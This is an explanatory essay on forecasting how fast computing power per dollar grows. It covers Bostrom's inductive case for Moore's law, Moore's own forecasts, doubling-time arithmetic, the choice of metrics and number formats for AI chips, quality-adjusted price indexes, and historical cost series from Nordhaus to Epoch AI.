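# Forecasting whether computing power will keep getting cheaper

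## The argument that computing power will keep getting cheaper

For most of the history of computers, a fixed sum of money has bought more calculation every year. Forecasting the price of computing means estimating how long this will continue and how fast. The quantity to forecast is the number of operations (elementary steps such as an addition) per second that a given sum buys, adjusted for inflation. People usually call the trend Moore's law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, though Moore's own claim was only about the number of components on a chip.

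The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper he first wrote in 1997, put the case for continued growth into one sentence of his conclusion. The past success of Moore's law gives "some inductive reason" to expect another ten or fifteen years of it, and the many promising technologies then under development support the prediction. Written out as premises and a conclusion:

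1. Computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar has grown exponentially for decades.
2. When a regularity has held for decades, that is some reason to expect it to hold for a while longer.
3. Engineers are developing many technologies that could greatly increase the computing power a buyer can procure.
4. Therefore computing power per dollar will probably keep growing at roughly the same rate for another ten to fifteen years.

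The past record shows how fast computing has become cheaper. Without it, a forecaster could say that computers will improve, but not whether the price of a calculation will halve in one year or in ten. The forecast also depends on the assumption that the past rate will continue. Bostrom leaves this inductive step unstated and claims little for it.

Bostrom expected the silicon technology of his day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, only ten years into a forecast covering ten to fifteen years. Computing power could keep growing after that only if new technologies took over. The candidates he listed were shorter wavelengths of light for printing circuits, chips with more layers, new materials, and many processors working in parallel. The list doesn't establish when any of these would be ready, and Bostrom concedes that a study of physical feasibility shows at best what will happen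 if people want it to happen, not when.

The record and the technologies also overlap as evidence more than the roboticist Hans Moravec's wording suggests. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he recalls that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chip progress was near its end, while solutions had been waiting for years in research laboratories. If a stock of unproven ideas helped to sustain the trend in earlier decades, finding such a stock again in 1997 mostly shows that conditions had not changed. That is useful to know, but it doesn't amount to a second, independent argument.

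The argument also depends on funding continuing to grow, a condition that appears only in one of Bostrom's notes. A new chip took about 400 engineers, a modern factory could cost over $2 billion, and the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development. These figures had been rising along with performance. Bostrom thought that funding would level off sooner or later and that progress could slow when it did.

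### Induction, extrapolation and the fifteen-year limit

Suppose a seven-year-old girl is 120 centimetres tall, and pencil marks on a door frame show that she has been growing six centimetres a year. Her parents expect her to be taller on her next birthday because she was taller on every earlier one. This is induction, an inference from observed cases to cases not yet observed. If they extend the line of pencil marks to predict that she will be 126 centimetres tall, they are extrapolating. The same line gives 228 centimetres at the age of twenty-five. Her parents can't tell from the pencil marks that this is wrong, but they know that other children stop growing in their teens. Those children are the reference class, the set of similar past cases whose outcomes help a forecaster judge the present one.

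Bostrom was certain that Moore's law must eventually fail. A result in physics called the Bekenstein bound limits how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy, so computers cannot improve forever within a fixed space. Spreading through space would not help for long, because even at the speed of light the reachable volume grows only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth.

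Those limits were remote, but Bostrom thought Moore's law would lose its credibility long before anyone came near them. He gave it little predictive power beyond "the next fifteen years". Processor speed might well keep doubling after 2012, he wrote, but nobody in 1997 could use the law to argue that it would. A forecaster looking further ahead would have to examine what is physically feasible and accept a wider range of dates.

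He gave fifteen years as an opinion and did not derive it, but the arithmetic of exponential growth gives some reason for a horizon of about that length.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If P₀ is computing power per dollar today and g is the continuous growth rate, then after t years

P(t) = P₀ × e^(gt).

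The doubling time T is the t at which e^(gt) equals 2, so T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. If the growth rate is quoted as a yearly increase r, then g = ln(1 + r).

Failing to convert between continuous and annual growth rates causes confusion. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, fitted a curve to 43 memory chips released between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, and reported that transistor density rose 31 percent a year, doubling about every 26 months. These figures roughly agree if 31 percent is the continuous rate (0.693 / 0.31 is 2.24 years, or 27 months). If density had instead risen by 31 percent from each year to the next, it would have doubled about every 31 months.

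Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the growth equation into

log₂ P(t) = log₂ P₀ + t / T,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. On a logarithmic scale every doubling takes up the same height on the page, whether from one to two or from one million to two million. This is why forecasters plot computing on such a scale: steady exponential growth looks straight, and a change in the growth rate shows up as a bend. Moravec's chart of computing power per $1,000 since 1900 bends upward. By his account, power rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, which works out at a doubling every four years and then every two.

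Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in long-range forecasts. Bostrom gives three doubling times for Moore's law: two years in the past, eighteen months as usually stated, and twelve months in the most recent data.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024 times | 32,768 times |
| 18 months | 59% | 102 times | 1,024 times |
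| 24 months | 41% | 32 times | 181 times |

So if two forecasters both expect the trend to continue but use different recent doubling times, their fifteen-year forecasts can differ by a factor of about 180.

### What Moore forecast in 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits (chips that combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon). *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts from manufacturing cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past a certain point defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965.

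Moore observed that the number of components per chip at which each component cost least had roughly doubled every year, and he saw "no reason to believe" that the rate would not stay nearly constant for at least ten years. The evidence was thin. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, he drew his line through five points on a logarithmic plot and extended it for a decade, from about 64 components to 65,000. He had forecast a thousandfold increase, and in 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the number he predicted.

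The 1965 article also forecasts cost, which retellings tend to omit. Moore expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years. That is a halving every eighteen months, slower than the doubling of components he expected every twelve months.

Ten years later, Moore (1975) divided this growth into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Annual doubling since 1959 implied that the number of components on a chip should have grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", by which he meant circuit and device designs that waste less of the surface. He argued that little room remained for such gains, because a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, already packed its components almost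 as tightly as possible. He thought better packing could add at most another factor of four, while chip area and line width would keep improving as before. He suggested that by the end of the decade the number of components might double every two years instead of every year.

The arithmetic is roughly right, since a factor of 640 is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months over sixteen years. Moore's change of method is more interesting. In 1965 he extended the trend line, but in 1975 he asked what had produced it, which let him predict a bend that the chart alone could not have revealed.

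Moore's reason was wrong. Mollick recounts that charge-coupled memories failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them. The slowdown came almost immediately instead of at the end of the decade, and the number of components per chip fell short of Moore's forecast, although he was right about it doubling every two years.

Mollick concludes more broadly that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed, and that the replacements made it look like one accurate prediction. The choice of data added to that impression. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he explained in 1979 that few products of those years came close to the limit of what the technology allowed. Leaving them out made sense because he was tracking that limit, but it means the smooth curve doesn't show what customers could buy. The law's fame is therefore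 poor evidence for the first premise of the inductive argument, which has to rest on data about computing power per dollar.

### From components to dollars

By the time Bostrom wrote, "Moore's law" referred to at least three claims, which Tuomi traces in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. In the 1980s, writers described the law as a doubling of transistors per chip every eighteen months. At the start of the 1990s, it commonly meant a doubling of processor power, and later in the decade many people took it to mean a doubling of computing power at fixed cost.

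Bostrom wrote in a note that it was unclear whether Moore's law meant a doubling time of one year, two years, or whatever the latest data showed, and whether it concerned the density of transistors or the speed of the resulting chip. The second ambiguity had done little harm so far because density and speed had risen together, but engineers might later find ways to increase computing power without making transistors smaller. He therefore proposed to restate the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, and to keep the old name for what he considered basically the same idea.

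Bostrom argued that what matters to a project with $100 million to spend is how much computing the money buys. His postscript of August 2000 discusses Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was then developing, which was to reach 10¹⁵ operations per second mainly by joining a great many processors rather than by making each one much faster. A law about single chips would leave out most of that gain. His paper also describes two computers ordered by the US government, one with 3 trillion operations per second for $94 million and a later one with 10 trillion for $85 million. The later order bought 3.7 times as much computing per dollar, before any correction for inflation.

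Restating the law in terms of cost makes it more useful but changes the evidence needed to support it. Decades of data on component counts support a claim about cost only if component counts and cost changed together. Bostrom asserted in the same postscript that they had, at the same pace. Tuomi argues that the common versions of the law, including the one about cost, had not held over the preceding decades. Settling this disagreement requires price data.

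### Why forecasters of AI wanted the result

Bostrom was writing about machine intelligence, and he used the hardware forecast to estimate when computers would be as powerful as a human brain. He estimated the brain's capacity in two ways. First, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. This gave 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ and treated as an upper bound. For the lower figure he relied on Moravec, who had compared the retina with robot vision programs and estimated that a computer would need 10⁹ instructions per second to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

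The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes six doublings and reaching 10¹⁷ takes sixteen. Using doubling times of twelve and eighteen months, Bostrom estimated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024 (simply doubling from the 1997 machine gives dates up to two years earlier). The method appealed to forecasters because even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the date by only a few years. Bostrom noted that an estimate ten times too low delays the date by only three to five years.

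The range from 2004 to 2008 has better support than the range from 2015 to 2024, because only the earlier range falls within the fifteen-year window in which he trusted Moore's law. For the later range, he said only that there was no direct reason to expect the law to fail after fifteen years, which is weaker support than a reason to expect it to continue.

Moravec used the same two supports, past trends and technologies under development, for a forecast more directly about price. He doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for far less. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) was more cautious about Moore's law, calling it "merely an observed regularity" that could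 in principle stop at any time. He still thought it reasonable to expect some continuation, and with a two-year doubling time he put the upper estimate of brain-scale hardware before 2019.

Cheaper computing would not produce artificial intelligence by itself. Bostrom listed hardware, software and input and output devices as separate requirements. He estimated that neuroscience would take about fifteen years to supply the principles for the software, but called this figure "a wild guess". In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent. Cheaper computing also does not guarantee that researchers will have more of it. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec observed that AI programs ran on about one million instructions per second for several decades because research budgets shrank as fast as computing power per dollar rose. Researchers went from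 using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon considered when machines might surpass human intelligence and chose not to assume that Moore's law would continue.

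## Deciding which quantity to forecast

Bostrom restates Moore's law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. A forecaster using this definition still has to choose which kind of arithmetic to measure, since a computer performs different kinds at different speeds, and whether the dollar buys part of a chip, rented time on one, or the electricity to run one.

The choice of quantity changes the answer a good deal. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues fitted trends to Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) from 2007 to 2025. GPUs now do most of the arithmetic in AI. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.4 years. Speed per dollar grew 40.8 percent a year, doubling every two years. The rate at which a dollar's worth of chip can fetch data from memory grew only 7.8 percent a year,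 doubling in about nine years.

### Price-performance and budget

The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) per second. Price-performance is FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware price. It answers the question of a buyer with a fixed sum to spend. If P is price-performance and B is the budget, the computing power C that the buyer can procure is

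C = P × B, and so log C = log P + log B.

The continuous growth rate of C is therefore the sum of the continuous growth rates of P and B. Yearly percentages don't add this way. If speed per dollar rises 40 percent and the budget doubles, computing power rises 180 percent, not 140 percent.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, publishes quarterly estimates of both factors. Its figures add up to $3.8 billion spent on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending grew 16-fold, the average dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing power, and the total computing power bought per quarter grew 40-fold. Of the total's 5.3 doublings, four came from larger budgets and 1.3 from price-performance. Mistaking the total for a measure of price-performance would suggest that computing power per dollar was doubling every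 six months, when it was doubling about every two years.

Forecasters can make the same mistake with trends in AI training. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), the computation used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since 2010, while hardware speed per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years. Most of the difference came from developers using more chips and running them for longer.

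Price-performance also depends on who is buying. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers almost six times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export controls, delivers about a third as much. But the TPU figure uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, a price no outside buyer could get. Epoch AI's headline growth rate of 49 percent a year is for an average weighted by spending, which also changes when buyers switch products. That average grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending.

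### Transistors, chips and whole machines

Counting transistors per chip, as Moore did, shows how much circuitry manufacturers can fit on a piece of silicon, but not what each transistor costs. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2020) calculates the cost of a transistor by multiplying the processing cost per unit area of silicon by the area each transistor occupies. If the processing cost stays the same, halving the area per transistor every three years lowers the cost per transistor by 21 percent a year, and halving it every two years lowers the cost by almost 30 percent a year. If the processing cost doubles while the area halves, density doubles but the cost per transistor stays the same.

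The link to speed has weakened too. Until about 2004, smaller transistors let Intel raise the clock speed of its processors, the number of basic steps they take each second. Then heat became a problem and clock speeds stopped rising, so Intel used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, which helps only if a program can divide its work among them. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) report in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that desktop processors' scores on SPEC, a standard set of test programs, rose 60 percent a year in the 1990s but only 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013.

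Speed per chip matters when a program has to run on a single device or there is room for only a few. It can rise simply because manufacturers sell bigger chips. The launch price of Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip rose 22.7 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, and its rated power rose from 171 to 1,100 watts.

The meaning of "one chip" has also changed. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs join two dies (separately cut pieces of silicon) in one package, which Del Sozzo and colleagues count as one GPU. If two dies cost twice as much as one, the speed per GPU doubles but the speed per dollar stays the same. Nvidia used "GPU" for the whole package in the Blackwell generation, but for each die when it announced the next generation, Rubin. A data series of speed per GPU has to use the same definition throughout.

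The speed of the world's largest machine determines when anyone could first run a given computation. It can grow even if price-performance doesn't improve, because a government can double it by ordering twice as many chips. It also exceeds the speed available to most people. Bostrom warned that his dates for brain-scale hardware were for the best experimental supercomputers, and that AI researchers might wait up to another ten years for machines that powerful.

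### Electricity and rented hours

An owner who expects to run a chip for years cares about the cost of each operation over its lifetime:

cost per operation = (purchase price + running costs) / (average achieved speed × seconds of use).

This cost can fall even when purchase prices don't, either because new chips need less electricity or because owners keep their chips longer. For today's AI chips, the purchase price makes up most of the cost. At an assumed price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running an 1,100-watt Nvidia B300 for five years costs about $4,800, not counting cooling. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of the older H100 at $26,000. If chips became much cheaper to buy but no more efficient, electricity would eventually limit how far the cost could fall. So far, Nvidia's chips have improved faster in performance per watt than in performance per dollar, so that limit has been falling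 too.

Many users rent chips rather than buy them, so the relevant price for them is that of a GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. This price covers the owner's electricity, idle time and profit as well as the chip. It can rise during a shortage even while the price-performance of new chips improves.

### How the number format changes the trend

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean less precision. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while AI programs can work with 16, 8 or even 4. Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less circuitry, so halving the bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed.

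Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and H100, released in 2022, show how this affects a trend. Epoch AI multiplies the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets by the number of bits, so that a chip doesn't score higher just by using shorter numbers. On this measure, the H100 gives 1.27 times as much computing power per dollar as the A100 at the prices Epoch AI uses for early 2023. The following comparison converts its figures back into ordinary FLOP/s, using the rule that halving the bits doubles the speed.

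| Format | A100, billion FLOP/s per 2025 dollar | H100, billion FLOP/s per 2025 dollar | Gain | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 12 | 15 | 1.27 times | 5.8 years |
| 16-bit | 24 | 31 | 1.27 times | 5.8 years |
| 8-bit | 24 | 61 | 2.54 times | 1.5 years |

The 8-bit row differs because the A100 has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers and must handle them at its 16-bit speed. It does have fast circuits for 8-bit whole numbers, and a program that can use whole numbers instead gains only the factor of 1.27. The 32-bit row refers to TF32, a format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 and that keeps the range of a 32-bit number but only about the precision of a 16-bit one. Programs that need full 32-bit precision run far more slowly on both chips. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but a forecaster can get a doubling time of six years or eighteen months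 from this same pair, depending on the number format.

The gap is smaller over longer periods but doesn't disappear. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends without adjusting prices for inflation and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.0 years at 16 bits and every 2.5 years at 32 bits. For chips with few 64-bit circuits, 64-bit speed per dollar took 14 years to double. Nvidia's top chips have become slower at 64 bits since 2022, so the newest model may be worse than its predecessor for a scientist who needs that precision.

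Mixing number formats within one series inflates the measured rate of progress. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at as few as 4, which gives a rate nearly double the one Del Sozzo and colleagues found. The B300's peak is 4,500 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, so the choice of format can triple a chip's rated speed. Shorter formats can't keep adding to the trend for long, since few bits remain to remove.

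### Peak speed and achieved speed

All these speeds are theoretical peaks, which a chip would reach only if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Since 2020, Nvidia has also quoted a doubled peak speed for calculations in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, because the chip can skip the zeros. Counting this feature raises the growth of 16-bit speed per dollar from 40.8 to 49.7 percent a year, but buyers benefit only if their data fit the pattern.

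Memory often sets a lower limit. Before a chip can multiply two numbers it has to fetch them, and its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can move to or from memory each second. A program's speed can't exceed the smaller of

peak speed and memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved.

To add two long lists of 32-bit numbers, a chip must read two numbers and write one for every addition, moving 12 bytes in total. One version of Nvidia's P100, from 2016, moves 732 billion bytes per second, so it can do at most 61 billion such additions per second, however fast its arithmetic units are. It can do many more operations per second when multiplying large tables of numbers, the main work in training AI models, because it uses each number many times after fetching it.

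A gap between peak and achieved speed can spoil a forecast if the ratio between them changes. If programs always reached 40 percent of peak, both speeds would grow at the same rate. But from 2007 to 2025, peak 16-bit speed grew 32.5 percent a year relative to memory bandwidth, so programs limited by memory bandwidth sped up much less than peak speed did. For the most memory-bound programs, the right measure is bandwidth per dollar, which doubles every nine years. Better software can narrow the gap by raising achieved speed on chips people already own.

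Benchmarks, which time real programs, avoid some of these problems. But few programs have stayed the same for decades, and a score on one kind of work may not predict speed on another. This is why long records mostly use peak speeds.

### Adjusting prices for quality

Economists face the same difficulty when they measure chip prices, because a processor sold in 2013 is a different product from one sold in 2003. A matched-model index follows each product from one period to the next and averages the price changes. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300. A year later it adds a chip that is 50 percent faster, also for $300, and leaves the old chip's price unchanged. The matched-model index shows no change, although $300 now buys 50 percent more speed. Tracking the rental price of an H100-hour over several years misses the improvements in newer chips in the same way.

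A hedonic index estimates how much buyers pay for quality and removes that part from the price change. Byrne and colleagues fitted this equation to Intel's list prices for each pair of neighbouring years:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × D.

D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, so its coefficient d is the change in the logarithm of price for a chip of constant performance. For 2012 and 2013 they estimated d at −0.251. Since e^(−0.251) is 0.78, a chip of constant performance became about 22 percent cheaper. Chaining these year-to-year changes gives a price index for the whole period.

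Byrne and colleagues built their index because they suspected that official US statistics were missing a fall in prices. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Producer Price Index, microprocessor prices almost stopped falling after 2009, but in the new index they kept falling as fast as before.

| Average yearly price change | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
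| Byrne and colleagues, using SPEC scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Byrne and colleagues, using technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Byrne and colleagues blamed a change in Intel's list prices. Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but of only about 20 percent of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012. Either Intel was giving large customers discounts that didn't appear on the list, or it was charging the listed prices and selling fewer of the old chips. In both cases, following old models would understate the fall in prices, so they used only the first four quarters of prices for each model. They preferred SPEC scores to technical features such as clock speed and the number of cores because those features barely improved after 2004, while chips kept running the SPEC test programs faster.

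Flamm reached the opposite conclusion from the same kind of price list. He controlled for about a dozen features, including clock speed, cores, memory and power, and used every monthly price he could collect. In his index, prices fell about 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, 35 percent a year from 2006 to 2009, and only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014, which is close to the official figure.

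Flamm's main objection to the rival index is that a chip's features affect its production cost as well as its speed, so leaving them out can distort the estimate even if the benchmark captures everything buyers want. In a simulated market where the true price fall was $10, a regression using speed alone put it at $75. Flamm also cites a 2017 study by Sawyer and So, which repeated the SPEC analysis with early prices only. Adding chip features made its estimates of the price fall after 2009 much smaller. The early prices also leave out the period after the first year, when Intel's processors usually sell in the largest numbers.

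Flamm looked for hidden discounts by comparing list prices with online retail prices for 163 processors, and found no change in their relationship after 2006. This evidence is limited because large computer makers don't pay retail prices, and his retail data end in 2010, just as the two indexes diverge most.

Flamm's method has its own weakness. It gives each processor design a separate price level, so if a new design is better value at launch, the regression attributes the difference to the design and not to falling prices. When Intel improves its range mainly by launching new designs and keeps old prices unchanged, the result is close to a matched-model index. Flamm's hedonic and matched-model indexes fell at similar rates after 2010, by 3.5 and 2.3 percent a year respectively.

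In a passage quoted in Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*, Byrne and colleagues also ask why computer prices fell so slowly if the processors inside were getting cheaper so quickly. They suggest that the official computer price indexes may have measurement problems too.

Dividing speed by price is more useful than either index for forecasting how much computing power a fixed sum will buy. The average list price of Intel's new desktop chips fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and their SPEC scores rose 29 percent a year from 2004. Together, these figures imply that speed per dollar rose about 45 percent a year, doubling in a little under two years. The price of a unit of speed then fell about 31 percent a year, more slowly than in the SPEC-based index. The index fell faster because Intel charged a steep premium for its fastest chips.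 In the regressions for 2006 to 2013, a chip with twice the performance typically cost around six times as much, so any given level of performance became cheap very quickly once faster chips arrived. A buyer who wants the most total speed for a fixed sum doesn't gain at that rate.

Every price also includes the seller's profit. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002) found that Intel's markups shrank substantially while its prices plunged in the 1990s. Some of the fall in price therefore came from thinner margins, which can't shrink forever. Nvidia's high margins now keep price-performance below what its manufacturing costs would allow.

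### Matching the measure to the question

A forecaster should divide computing speed by whichever resource limits the user. For a buyer with a fixed budget, that means FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar, using the number format the buyer's programs use and prices the buyer can get. For someone who rents computers, the forecaster should use the price of rented time, and for an owner short of electricity, speed per watt. If the programs spend most of their time waiting for memory, memory bandwidth should replace FLOP/s. The speed of the largest machine is the right measure only when the question is whether anyone could run the computation at any price.

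## Putting together the historical record

Researchers have to assemble a long record of price-performance from different measurements, because nobody has run the same program on every computer since 1900. Early adding machines could only add. Later machines used relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then microchips, and researchers timed them on whatever work was usual at the time. To draw one curve through all of them, a researcher must decide which machines to include and how many additions on a desk calculator are equivalent to one run of a modern test program.

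### From clerks to microprocessors

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, tracked the cost of a calculation from pencil and paper in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006, using prices and speeds for 253 devices. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For the oldest machines, he had little more than their addition times. For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, he used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had calibrated against the performance of real machines. For later ones, he used benchmarks such as SPEC.

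A similar formula by Moravec shows how such conversions work:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8].

The divisor is the average time an operation takes, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The first bracket measures how much information each operation handles, so a machine with more memory or longer numbers scores higher at the same speed. Memory has little effect, since doubling it on a machine with about a million words of memory and 32-bit numbers raises the first bracket only from 42 to 43.

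Nordhaus converted speed into cost by assuming that each machine incurred 10 percent a year in real interest and 10 percent in depreciation and ran 2,000 hours a year, then adding estimated running costs. By this measure, a calculation in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost in 1850, after adjusting for inflation.

He then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of cost and let the slope change at dates he had chosen, a method called spline regression:

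ln(cost) = a + b₀t + b₁ × max(0, t − 1945) + b₂ × max(0, t − 1955) + …

Here t is the calendar year, and the slope in any period is the sum of the coefficients up to that point. For 1975 to 1985 the sum is −0.216, so cost fell at a continuous rate of 21.6 percent a year. At that rate, the amount of computing a dollar bought doubled every 0.693 / 0.216 = 3.2 years.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (continuous rate) | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
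|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | no measurable trend |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 stand out clearly from the scatter in the data. Nordhaus could not determine when the slower stretch of the 1960s and 1970s began or what caused it. His average rate since 1945 is 45 percent a year, a doubling every year and a half, but rates varied widely over that time. Over fifteen years, computing per dollar would grow by a factor of 26 at the slowest post-war rate in the table and by a factor of about 69,000 at the fastest.

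The figures from before 1945 are much less reliable. Nordhaus and an assistant found performance data for 32 older technologies but considered the speeds and prices reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of an early machine's speed can differ by a factor of three, and results also depended on the operator. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion won four of five events against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan.

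### How far the long series are independent

Moravec's chart of computing power per $1,000 came before Nordhaus's study, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made this kind of chart famous. Bostrom used Moravec's chart in 2000 to illustrate his claim that computing power had doubled every eighteen months to two years for half a century.

*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, compares several later efforts. Koh and Magee compiled a series of millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per dollar, and Muehlhauser and Rieber extended it to 2014. The extended series rises by 14.2 powers of ten in 74 years, doubling every 1.6 years. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) found that MIPS per dollar doubled every 1.7 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 2.3 years.

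The early (2001) and final (2007) versions of Nordhaus's study report almost the same growth in computer power, if AI Impacts is right that the 2001 figure is an ordinary yearly increase. *The Progress of Computing* (2001) gives 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. The 2007 paper gives 45 percent a year since 1945, but this is a continuous rate, equal to an increase of 57 percent each year.

For the decades after 1940, every estimate based on instructions or standard operations gives a doubling time between 1.5 and 1.7 years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates rest on closer to two independent collections of data than four. Koh and Magee took most of their data from Moravec, and so did Nordhaus in 2001. Sandberg and Bostrom used John McCallum's list of computer prices and speeds, as did Nordhaus in his 2007 paper.

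The series differ widely before 1940. Moravec's figures double every four years. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series grows by a factor of about 250 in 48 years, doubling every six years. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain between a skilled clerk and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. A forecaster who claims a century of steady exponential growth has to rely on these decades, and the estimates for them differ too much to support the claim.

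### Processors after 2000

Nordhaus's data stop in 2006, around the time the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends his approach to 2022 using central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. The paper uses scores from three editions of the SPEC benchmark, linked through machines that appear in more than one edition. It then matches the chips to release prices from three websites, one of which seems to collect its prices from Amazon and eBay.

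SPEC scores measure either how fast a machine finishes a single task or how many tasks it completes in a given time. The distinction matters because modern chips have many cores. Single-task scores began to improve more slowly around 2005, while the scores for many tasks kept improving at the old rate for about another ten years. Overall CPU performance rose roughly a hundredfold after 2000, or a doubling about every three and a half years, not adjusted for price.

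Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computing has continued to fall rapidly but more slowly than before. Their working paper dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, while the peer-reviewed version, *21st century progress in computing*, dates it to 2010. Hampton (2023), summarising the working paper, also describes a slight slowdown around 2010. The working paper's spline regression lets the slope change only in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because chips had recently begun to run into limits on heat and power, and 2015 mainly to space the dates evenly. The regression therefore could not place a slowdown in 2010, so the mid-2010s date partly reflects the method.

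These figures also do not exactly continue Nordhaus's curve, because he priced whole computers. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 covered the case, disk drive and software, which were probably not getting cheaper as fast as the processor.

AI Impacts found that progress slowed more sharply for the cheapest hardware available at each date. From 2011 to 2017, 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar grew at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years.

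### AI chips

GPUs have a shorter history and better specification sheets. In 2022, Epoch AI merged two earlier datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released from 2006 to 2021. Across all of them, 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 models used in well-known machine-learning projects, and 2.95 years for the models with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month.

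The difference between the doubling times of 2.46 and 2.07 years may be due to chance, since the interval for the 26 machine-learning GPUs runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI also suggested that laboratories had been buying better GPUs relative to what was on sale, in which case their faster trend reflects purchasing choices as well as engineering. It considered a doubling time below two years implausible. That judgement fitted the chips of the time, but the data don't include Nvidia's H100 or any later chips.

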